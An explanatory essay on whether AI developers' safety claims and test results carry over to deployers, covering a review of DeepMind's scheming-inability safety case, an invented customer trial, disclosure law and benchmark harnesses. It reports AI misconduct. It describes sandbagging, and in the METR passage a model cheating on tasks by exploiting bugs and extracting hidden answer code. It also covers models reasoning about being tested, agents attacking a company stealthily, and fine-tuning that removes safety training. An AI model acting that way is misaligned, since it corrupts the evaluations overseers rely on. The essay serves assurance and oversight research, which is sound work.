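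Six reviewers led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months on this case and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do and for releasing its tests, but they couldn't establish exactly what the case covered. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory that turn a model into an agent, or whether "internal deployment" meant use only within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

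The reviewers challenged the first premise with examples of people causing great damage without stealth. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold. Both events were also accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur would have gone unnoticed. But they do show that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do great harm, which makes it hard to argue that only an exceptionally stealthy model could cause such damage.

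The reviewers found the second premise somewhat better supported. They thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers also noted that developers are trying to give models situational awareness and planning skill because customers want agents that have them, so a claim that a model lacks these abilities is likely to become outdated quickly. DeepMind extended its claim only to immediate successors within four months, and the reviewers wanted measurable criteria for when it would stop applying.

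They judged the case by the standard they would apply to a decision to deploy a model, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or meant it as research. If it was meant as research, some of the criticism is harsh. But a customer who wants to rely on the case has to apply the stricter standard.

### The RobotCorp trial

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues then tried to use DeepMind's case as a customer would. Their main purpose was to test a method for showing that decision-makers understand a safety case, so their findings about component claims are partly a by-product. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the safety experts and decision-makers of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its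 chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software. RobotCorp's existing safety case adequately covers code written by people, and the team had to address what the agent might add. The company wants the risk of injury to be very low and losses from faulty code to stay below $10 million.

The team first considered deploying the agent for general use and relying on DeepMind's case for the risk of scheming. It met three obstacles.

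DeepMind's claim covered Google's internal use, where DeepMind could assume that its own staff and systems would be watching the model. RobotCorp would be buying the model without those people and systems. DeepMind presented its argument as showing that the model was unable to cause severe harm, but Barrett and colleagues conclude that it was arguably an argument that DeepMind could control the model.

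**The harm threshold was too high.** The reviewers read DeepMind's claim as covering only losses above $1 billion, which is 100 times RobotCorp's limit. Even if the claim were true, the model might still write code that makes a robot crush somebody's hand, the kind of accident RobotCorp most needed to prevent.

**The case had unresolved defeaters**, or reasons to doubt it. DeepMind had identified some itself, and the reviewers had added others. One was that an AI system may act faster than its overseers can respond, even if it is poor at hiding. RobotCorp's team eventually listed 18 defeaters in its own case and classed 11 of them as attacks on the inability argument. A customer that adopts a supplier's argument also inherits its defeaters, usually with less access to the evidence that might resolve them.

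The team responded by narrowing the use to product code and writing a new claim that the agent had a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm meant a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products containing the agent's code. The team allotted half of this probability to human malice, a quarter to mistakes and a quarter to scheming. It admitted that it had not derived the overall figure from anything, and it left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases that it didn't write.

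For scheming, the team withdrew DeepMind's assumption that oversight good enough for human employees would be good enough for an AI system. The assumption contained no quantity, so no measurement could count for or against it. The team replaced it with a testable claim that RobotCorp's checks would catch at least a stated proportion of harmful changes planted by an adversary who codes as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. Physical limits on the robots, which no software could override, would provide a second defence. The team limited the claim about the checks to a specific model version, set of permissions and scaffold (the software through which a model acts as an agent). If any of these changed, the agent could still propose code but couldn't add it to the product until RobotCorp had repeated the tests.

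None of this gave RobotCorp a safety case for deploying the agent. The team hadn't gathered evidence for the new controls or set the proportion of attacks the controls had to catch. It therefore reduced the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for work on the controls.

The trial used an invented company and one published safety case, and Barrett led both the trial and the earlier review. Another team might well have designed different controls. But the first two obstacles follow from the scope of DeepMind's claim, so any customer outside Google with a lower tolerance for harm would face them. The trial is weaker evidence that customers can overcome the obstacles with enough work, because RobotCorp's team stopped before the hardest part.

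### What Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply

According to Barrett and colleagues, developers of the most capable models don't currently supply component safety cases that customers can use. Developers publish other documents about their models, but a customer needs a claim it can fit into its own argument. Their paper recommends that developers ship three things with each model.

- **Conditions of use.** The developer would state the assumptions under which its claim holds and the duties these place on the customer, as a safety manual does. In the specimen for the hospital, these are the entries in the table.
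- **Failure and vulnerability analysis.** The developer would describe the ways in which the model can fail, scheme or succumb to an attack. It would add an analysis of reliability, so that customers could work out how often their own controls would have to act.
- **Capability data tied to an identified configuration.** The developer would publish test results in a form that customers could use to decide how able an opponent their controls must withstand. RobotCorp's team had to assume an adversary as good as its best reviewer. With such data it could have based that choice on evidence, and reconsidered it when the model changed.

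The conditions of use look easiest to supply, since a developer knows, or could record, the circumstances in which it tested its model. The failure analysis is harder. Barrett and colleagues want it to be good enough for customers to enumerate hazards from it, but a developer could honestly provide only a list of known failures, with rates where it has measured them. A customer might treat that list as complete, like the list of a motor-operated valve's three failure modes, and design controls only for the failures on it.

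The capability data matter most to customers whose models can take actions. A hospital whose model only drafts text needs to know how often the model makes ordinary mistakes more than how skilled it is at sabotage.

### Which claims survive the sale

Whether a developer's claim is useful to a customer depends on what the claim is based on. A claim that was true when the developer made it may no longer hold after the model is sold.

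| What the claim rests on | The claim | After the sale | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause the harm in any realistic setting | Survives, if the evidence allows for what customers may add | Becomes harder to defend as models improve |
| Alignment | The model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended | Survives, if the model behaves the same way in the customer's setting | Barrett and colleagues know of no such component case |
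| The developer's oversight | The developer's controls would prevent the harm | Lapses wherever those controls are absent | The customer has to build and test its own |

A claim of inability would be the most convenient for a customer, because it would need no assumptions about oversight. It would still need conditions, since a customer can give a model tools, memory or further training that the developer never tested. McDermid and colleagues also doubt how strong such an argument can be when nobody fully understands how the model works internally. Barrett and colleagues expect the argument to fail for the most capable models. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

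A claim that the model is aligned would suit customers just as well, but no one can justify one. McDermid and colleagues also discuss deference, in which an AI adviser vouches for the model, as a way around this difficulty. They are sceptical because two models with similar training data may have similar blind spots, so the adviser could miss the failures it was supposed to find.

Claims that rest on the developer's oversight are the weakest after a sale, but they don't always lapse completely. A developer that supplies its model through an API can keep running some of its filters and monitoring, and could list them as part of the product. A customer that downloads the weights has only the controls it installs itself. In both cases, the customer loses the protection of the developer's staff, who may have been reading the model's work before anyone used it.

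None of these arguments would help the hospital much with drafts that omit a blood thinner. The model is clearly able to leave one out, even a well-aligned model could do so by mistake, and the developer's staff don't read the hospital's drafts. For this hazard, the hospital needs a claim about measured performance, like the specimen claim, which remains valid after the sale as long as its conditions hold.

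### The electric motor

McDermid and colleagues have a more basic objection. In their experience, claims about parts out of context are difficult to justify because the supplier has to analyse every way a customer might use the part. Their example, on which one of them advised, is a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. It might also drive only the rear wheels, with one motor on the axle or one at each wheel. Analysing all these possibilities was more complex than analysing an actual design. If covering every use is this difficult for a motor with a handful of layouts, it seems hopeless for a model that people can use for almost anything.

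A supplier doesn't have to cover every use. The motor's maker could restrict its claim to cars with one motor at each rear wheel. It would then have only one layout to analyse, and a carmaker that preferred another would be no worse off than if the maker had claimed nothing. Similarly, the specimen claim covers only discharge summaries for adults on general wards.

This reply works, but it concedes a lot. Lee and colleagues point out that prompts, retrieved documents, tools and the users' way of working all strongly affect what a model does, so nobody can assess its safety apart from the system around it. To make a definite claim, a developer has to specify most of these in its conditions. The more it specifies, the closer it comes to analysing one particular system, which is what McDermid and colleagues recommend. A developer also seems unlikely to do this for more than a few common uses.

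A firm between the developer and the hospital might do it instead. McDermid and colleagues sketch a modular safety case with separate arguments for the general-purpose model, for a model adapted to one purpose, and for the system in which people use it. A company that sells discharge-summary software to many hospitals could write the argument for the adapted model. It would choose the instructions and the format of the extracts, test the result once, and offer each hospital the same claim with the same conditions. The developer would then have to provide only what such companies need, including a model version that does not change.

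Each firm in this chain may want to keep its argument secret and pass on only the claim and its conditions. Adler and Klaes think modular cases can protect trade secrets only up to a point, because organisations know different things and so can find different flaws. Barrett's reviewers could look for flaws in DeepMind's argument because DeepMind had published it. A hospital that receives only a claim and a list of conditions can check whether it meets the conditions, but it would need somebody independent to have examined the argument connecting the conditions to the claim.

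## What developers tell deployers, and what is missing

Developers don't yet sell general-purpose models with component claims like the specimen, so the hospital has to start from the documents they supply. This is usually a model card, which describes what the model is for, how its developer trained it and how well it did in tests. For the most capable models, developers often publish a longer document called a system card, which also covers safety tests and safeguards.

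These documents can be long. OpenAI's document for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns 28 such documents into trading cards. The site highlights Astra's results in advanced mathematics and in learning unfamiliar games, neither of which would help the hospital estimate how often the model leaves a drug out of a summary.

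### Ten kinds of data

One can compare the hospital's needs with two lists. The first, Annex XII of the EU AI Act (reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XII*), sets the minimum that a developer of a general-purpose model must tell firms that build the model into their own systems. The second is the 100 indicators on which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers for what they disclose.

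| Data | The hospital's question | In Annex XII? | Among the Index's indicators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses | Did the developer mean the model for this job? | Yes | Yes |
| Test conditions | What instructions and software did the developer use? | Only the type and origin of test data | Yes, as code and prompts |
| Item-level results | Which test records went wrong? | No | No |
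| Failure rates with uncertainty | How many drafts will omit a drug, and how sure is the developer? | No | Test results, but not their uncertainty |
| Known weaknesses | What should the hospital test first? | No | Yes, as risks |
| Behaviour at the limits | What happens when a record is nearly too long? | Only the maximum size | No |
| Training-data facts | Did the model learn from records like these? | Yes, where applicable | Yes, 20 indicators |
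| Version identity | Is this the model that the developer tested? | Only a release date and related software versions | Yes |
| Change notices | When must the hospital test again? | No | Yes, as a change log |
| Incident history | What has gone wrong for other customers? | No | Security and misuse only |

A "yes" in the last column means that Wan and colleagues looked for the information, not that developers publish it.

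Item-level results, which give the outcome for each test record, are probably the least familiar entry. Suppose the developer tests its model on 2,000 patients' records and ten of the drafts omit a medicine, a rate of 5 per 1,000. Eight of the ten omissions come from the 100 longest records, so the rate is 80 per 1,000 for long records and about 1 per 1,000 for the rest. If a fifth of this hospital's records are long, because it treats many elderly patients, it should expect about 17 omissions per 1,000 drafts, but it will expect 5 if it sees only the average. With item-level results, the hospital could spot the pattern and estimate its own rate, though only roughly, because the estimate would rest on eight failures.

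The uncertainty of a rate matters almost as much as the rate. The hospital's pharmacist found six omissions in 2,000 drafts, or 3 per 1,000, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 6.5 per 1,000 (the 95 per cent confidence interval). Over a year's 200,000 drafts, clinicians would have between about 220 and about 1,300 omissions to catch. If the pharmacist had found 60 omissions in 20,000 drafts, the rate would be the same, but the range would narrow to about 2.3 to 3.9 per 1,000. If a system card gives only "0.3 per cent", the hospital can't tell which range applies.

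The maximum input size has a similar weakness. The hospital can use it to work out which records are too long for the model to accept, but not whether the model starts missing drugs in records half that length.

The Index's incident indicators cover security breaches and misuse, not errors such as an omitted blood thinner. The hospital could search the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). But the database relies on public submissions and news reports, so an error that a clinician noticed and corrected is unlikely to appear in it.

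### What the law requires

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires developers to provide documentation to firms that integrate their models. The documentation must enable those firms to understand a model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own obligations under the Act. It must include at least the information listed in Annex XII.

Annex XII has 11 entries. Eight give a general description of the model, including its intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. The other three cover the technical means of integrating the model, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the data used to train and test it. No entry covers the model's limitations, except arguably the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and a developer could complete all 11 without reporting any test results.

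Whether that would satisfy the Article is debatable. An integrator can learn little about a model's limitations from its parameter count, so a hospital that wants failure rates can appeal to the Article's wider aim. But the Article also protects the developer's trade secrets and confidential business information, and Annex XII has no specific entry the hospital could cite.

Regulators are entitled to more information than deployers. Article 53(1)(a) requires a developer's technical documentation to include the results of evaluating the model, but the developer gives this documentation to the authorities on request, not to its customers. The main authority is the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. Many developers also follow the EU's Code of Practice, which is a voluntary way to show compliance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)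 explains that signatories with the most capable models must submit a report on risks, safeguards and outside evaluations before release. They publish summaries of the report only when doing so is necessary to reduce risks. A regulator may therefore already have some of the evidence that the hospital lacks.

The Code contains a standard form for documenting a model. The form covers some things that Annex XII lacks, such as the model's version, the reasoning behind its training methods and its energy use, but it omits test results. A signatory must answer a downstream provider's request for the documentation within 14 days unless it has a legitimate reason for delay. It must also update the form when the model changes materially. The signatory only has to supply the form on request, so a hospital that wants to hear about changes has to keep asking or get a promise of notice in its contract.

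Not every deployer can make such a request. The documentation goes to the firm that builds a system on the model, so a hospital that buys a finished tool depends on what the seller passes on. The Code's documentation commitments also exclude free and open-source models, except the most capable ones. A hospital that downloads an excluded model gets whatever the developer chose to publish. The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models and will begin in August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

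Article 25(4) could give the hospital more information. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and the supplier of any component in it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could cover item-level results, failure rates and notice of changes. The Article exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. The AI Office may publish voluntary standard terms for these agreements.

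The hospital cannot expect this soon. Its tool would be high-risk only in certain circumstances, for instance if it were a medical device that an outside body had to assess. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until then, the hospital can get such an agreement only by bargaining, and one hospital has little leverage over a large developer.

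American regulators chose a more specific list for health software. A 2024 federal rule, HTI-1, required makers of certified patient-record software to let users see the "source attributes" of any predictive decision tools they supply with it. These include the intended use, uses to avoid, training data, performance measures and update plans, which cover several of the gaps in Annex XII. But the duty falls on the maker of the record software, who would still have to get many of the facts from the model's developer. The requirement is also unlikely to last. The US health department proposed removing it in December 2025 as part of a wider deregulation, so hospitals can't rely on it in their planning.

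### How much developers disclose

For the 2025 Index, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on their flagship models. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

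The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, rightly advises caution about reading the 2025 drop as a sharp rise in secrecy, because the researchers had changed the criteria. They had also added companies they hadn't scored before, including xAI. Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't, which a change of criteria can't explain.

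A deployer can get more information by choosing its supplier carefully. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses. The four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what goes into their models. Open weights are a less reliable sign of transparency. Among companies that release their weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

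Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions before may score well by recalling the answers, in which case the score overstates how well it will do on new material. They also found that companies generally published evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail about the methods for outsiders to repeat them. A hospital can read that a model did well on a medical test and still be unable to find out whether it would do equally well with the hospital's instructions.

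A high score also doesn't mean that a developer will supply what the hospital's assurance case needs. Nine of the indicators concern computing resources, including the water and energy used in training, which matter to other readers. Another 20 concern training data and are more relevant, but even a full description of the data wouldn't let the hospital predict its omission rate. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about fairness. It argues that researchers still know little about how development choices affect the people who eventually deal with a model, so developers should fund research on that question, while deployers, who are closer to those people, should test their own systems. The same division of work makes sense for missing medicines.

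The scores are also becoming outdated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) bases them on models that include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Free Systems lists eight OpenAI models released after o3, between August 2025 and September 2026. The Index is therefore better evidence of companies' disclosure habits than of what they disclose about a current model.

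Several developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most developers scored near zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The scores measure written commitments, so a developer may do more or less than its framework requires, but a deployer can't rely on a search for unknown risks that the developer hasn't promised to make.

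### What deployers do with the documents

Better documents will help only if deployers use them. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) studied people who build software on models that others trained. The researchers analysed hour-long interviews with 16 practitioners and a survey of 86, then sorted 874 entries from the AI Incident Database into the types of failure the interviewees had described.

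The survey asked how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that various problems made AI failures hard to deal with. Poor documentation averaged 4.26, tied with shortage of staff for the highest score. But ten of the eleven problems averaged at least 4. Respondents seem to have agreed with nearly everything, so we can learn little from how the problems ranked. One interviewee gave more informative evidence, complaining that publicly available benchmarks often didn't match the tasks and subjects that mattered to the project. The hospital has the same difficulty with scores in mathematics and games.

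The interviews also suggest that many deployers pay little attention to the information they already have. Only five of the 16 described studying information about a model's risks or reliability early in a project, and three described examining the data behind the model. Eight relied on the supplier to have taken precautions. One said that many people choose Meta's models and that "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". But 14 tested for failures later, although some only tried a few questions and read the answers.

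These habits matter because reliability failures are common. Gao and colleagues found them in about half of the incidents (440 of 874). Deployers can also be poor at providing information themselves. Writing clear documentation was among the practices survey respondents followed least often, and between 24 and 34 per cent gave it low priority, depending on the kind of failure. A hospital that buys its tool from a software company may therefore learn even less about the model than the company did.

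A hospital would probably be more careful than the deployers in this study. Gao and colleagues deliberately left out fields where strict safety engineering is already compulsory, and only two of their interviewees worked on systems whose failure could kill or injure someone or cause serious damage. Still, a hospital's software team may well include people with the same training and habits as the interviewees.

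### Reasons for withholding data

Developers have several reasons for not telling deployers more, and each is convincing for some rows of the table and weak for others.

Protecting trade secrets is the reason for withholding information that has the clearest legal backing. A rival could learn a great deal from details of a model's training data, but very little from how often the model omits drugs from discharge summaries. Yet Annex XII requires developers to disclose the architecture and number of parameters, which would interest rivals but hardly help the hospital, and doesn't require them to disclose failure rates, which the hospital needs. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose most of what the Index covers and still compete. Other developers might find this harder, since IBM's business customers may be more willing than consumers to pay for documentation.

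The risk of misuse justifies secrecy about a narrower range of facts. If a developer published the exact prompts that defeat its model's safeguards, attackers would use them. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend publishing documentation on many matters but omitting details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors and organisations that share security information can still see them. (This is Anthony Barrett, not the Stephen Barrett who reviewed DeepMind's safety case.) Nobody could attack the hospital by learning that its model performs poorly on long records, so the risk of misuse doesn't justify withholding ordinary error rates.

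Developers also have good reason to keep test questions private, because published questions can end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. If the questions contain patients' records, privacy is a further reason. But to find the pattern in the earlier example, the hospital would need only the length of each record and whether the draft omitted a drug.

A more serious objection is cost, because a developer can't measure a separate failure rate for every job customers might give its model. Raman and colleagues also warn that disclosure can do harm if people must work too hard to benefit from it. The hospital's staff might spend weeks on a 28,000-word system card without finding anything they can use. Passing on individual results from tests already run would cost the developer far less than running new ones. The hospital or its software supplier would probably have to pay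 for new tests on discharge summaries. Barrett, Newman and colleagues suggest that each organisation take on the tasks for which it has much better information or ability than others in the chain. By that rule, the developer should report version changes and its existing results, and the hospital should count omissions in its own drafts.

A developer may also fear that its figures will mislead people. A rate of 3 per 1,000 looks exact, and a busy hospital might copy it into its assurance case even though the developer measured it on quite different records. The interviews by Gao and colleagues suggest that this worry is realistic, given how many deployers trusted their supplier. But without a figure the hospital will have to guess, and its guess may be less accurate than the developer's rate. The developer could solve most of the problem by printing the uncertainty and the test conditions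 next to the rate. It might still fear that customers would treat the figure as a promise, but that is a matter for the contract.

### Telling different people different things

Most of these objections are to publication, and they are much weaker if the developer shares data only with people who need it. The developer could publish intended uses, known weaknesses, failure rates with their test conditions, and a log of changes. It could give customers item-level results under a confidentiality agreement and notify them before a version changes. An independent auditor could inspect the test questions, the training data and the details of security vulnerabilities, and report whether this evidence supports the developer's claims.

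In one way, this arrangement would suit the hospital better than full publication, since its staff couldn't assess a developer's training data even if they had it. But they would have to trust the auditor's competence and independence. They would also need to know what the auditor had examined, because an auditor who checked only for security vulnerabilities could honestly approve a model that often omits medicines. And if every hospital must keep its supplier's results secret, two hospitals that notice the same odd pattern can't discuss it, and researchers who might have explained it never see it.

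For that reason, it seems best to make publication the default and have the developer justify each exception. The developer could justify withholding a prompt that defeats its safeguards, but not withholding the fact that most omissions occurred in the longest records. Even with that fact, the hospital still has to find out how many of its own records are long, which neither the developer nor an auditor can do without access to them.

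## Whether a developer's test results hold in the deployer's system

The hospital's use of a model can differ from the developer's tests in more ways than the length of patients' records. A configuration is a particular version of a model together with everything around it that affects its output. A test result from one configuration holds in another only if the differences between them don't matter to the claim the result is meant to support. The table lists the main kinds of difference, with invented examples of how each could affect whether the model omits medicines.

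| What differs | Example in the hospital | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions ask for a single page | The model drops a drug to save space |
| Retrieved documents | Part of the record is a poor scan | The model can't read a drug's name |
| Tools | The model can look up the pharmacy's list | It finds a missing drug, or copies an old list |
| Fine-tuning | The software supplier trained the model on past summaries | It learns to omit what past authors omitted |
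| Language | Some patients bring letters from abroad | It doesn't recognise a foreign brand name |
| Users | Clinicians paste in their own notes | It has to choose between two lists |
| Model version | The developer has released an update | The omission rate rises or falls |
| Serving software | The host runs a compressed copy of the model | The model makes slightly more mistakes |

To rely on the developer's result, the hospital would have to argue as follows:

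1. The developer measured a certain omission rate in its own configuration.
2. The hospital's configuration differs from the developer's only in certain listed ways.
3. Those differences, taken together, don't raise the rate by more than a stated amount.
4. Therefore the hospital's rate is at most the developer's rate plus that amount.

The second step requires a complete list of differences, and the hospital was trying to avoid having to make such a list for failure modes. Differences are easier to list completely, because people chose most of the settings and could write them down. But the third step is hard to justify without testing, since a setting that looks trivial can have a large effect.

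### One model with two scores

A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. It controls what the model receives at each step and what the model can keep from earlier steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results with two harnesses, both published on the same day in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions.

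The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The two scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works on a problem before it acts, but the gap is large at every setting.

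| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did better at the lowest effort than it did at the highest effort without it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of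 Astra support its explanation.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, about eight times Sol's score, so the improvement was real but smaller than it looked.

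Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the adapter to measure what a model can do with its developer's own features. A deployer wants to know how well the model will perform in the deployer's software, which may not resemble either setup.

The effect is probably much smaller for a discharge summary than for a long game, because the model can usually write the summary in response to one request. But the hospital's software might send long records in several parts and delete the oldest part when it runs out of room. If the list of medicines comes first, the model may then write the summary without it. The developer could have tested the same model on the same record and found no omission.

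### What the tester counts as success

Two people can also get different results from the same test runs if they score them differently. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

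| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which seems right for a deployer that wants the task done properly. But METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A deployer with different prompts might see a different rate of cheating, even if it scored the results the same way.

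The hospital could have a similar problem without any cheating. Suppose the developer counted omissions with a program that searched each draft for the names of the patient's medicines. A draft that wrongly listed the blood thinner under "medicines stopped" would pass, although the family doctor would conclude that the patient no longer needed it. The hospital can't detect this from the omission rate alone. It needs the scoring rule, and preferably some of the drafts that passed.

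A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) can also measure something different from what its name suggests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) analysed questions from 20 benchmarks. One set of civil service examination questions was meant to test logical reasoning but also demanded considerable ability in several other areas. Some tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the research, reports in its summary, *ADeLe*, that the same model can score above 90 per cent on an easy reasoning benchmark and below 15 per cent on a hard one.

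Zhou and colleagues explain that question design can distort scores, as can overlap with the training data. Multiple-choice questions allow the model to guess. A question that requires ten simple additions to all be correct looks like a test of harder arithmetic, but it mostly gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Discharge summaries can have the same effect, because a summary for a patient with 15 medicines gives the model 15 chances to leave one out.

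### Models that recognise a test

Also, if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, its test results won't transfer to the deployer's system, however closely the developer has copied the deployer's prompts and software.

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This shows that the model could take account of being evaluated, but not that it behaved better as a result. METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI had been able to detect and report the behaviour. METR would worry more if a future model appeared to misbehave much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot settle whether it had, since evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

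This is not a very serious worry for missing medicines. A model that overlooks a drug in a long record is unlikely to have held back a better draft. The hospital can also have a pharmacist check drafts produced for real patients, so there is no separate test for the model to recognise. The worry is greater for the agent that organises patients' care through a computer account. Its developer may have tested how it handles confidential messages only in a simulated office, and the hospital can't safely give it opportunities to misbehave in the real one.

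### Fine-tuning by the deployer

The hospital's software supplier might fine-tune the model on several thousand good summaries to teach it the house style. This could reduce omissions, but it could also weaken behaviour that the developer tested but the new examples don't cover, such as refusing harmful requests.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews several experiments showing that people can remove a model's safety training fairly cheaply while keeping most of its abilities. It also covers a study which found that fine-tuning on benign, commonly used datasets can accidentally weaken safety behaviour, both in open models and in models that customers fine-tune through an API. Emergent misalignment, found later, is a more extreme case of fine-tuning changing a model's behaviour beyond the subject of the training.

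The experiments that Williams and colleagues cite show that a deployer needs evidence about its own fine-tuned model, but most date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how much safety behaviour a current model would lose. The developer can't provide this evidence in advance because it can't predict every modification that customers will make. The supplier can test the modified model, but it may not know which behaviour the developer's safety training was meant to produce, so it may not know which tests to repeat. The developer could give customers safety tests to run before and after fine-tuning.

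### Which model the interface serves

Even if the hospital changes nothing, it may not receive the model that the developer tested. Many firms sell access to open models that they run on their own computers. To save money, a firm may quantize a model (store its weights less precisely). It may also add a watermark (a statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-made), fine-tune the model further, or set up the software incorrectly. In all these cases, the customer still sees the same model name.

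Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a statistical test that customers can use to detect such changes. The customer sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the host, and collects several answers from each. The test then compares pairs of answers, counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). It combines these counts into a measure of distance:

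distance = average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two from the host, but an answer from the trusted copy and one from the host agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the customer pools all the answers, splits them randomly into two groups and recalculates the distance, repeating this many times. If hardly any of the splits give a distance as large as 6, the two sources are probably different.

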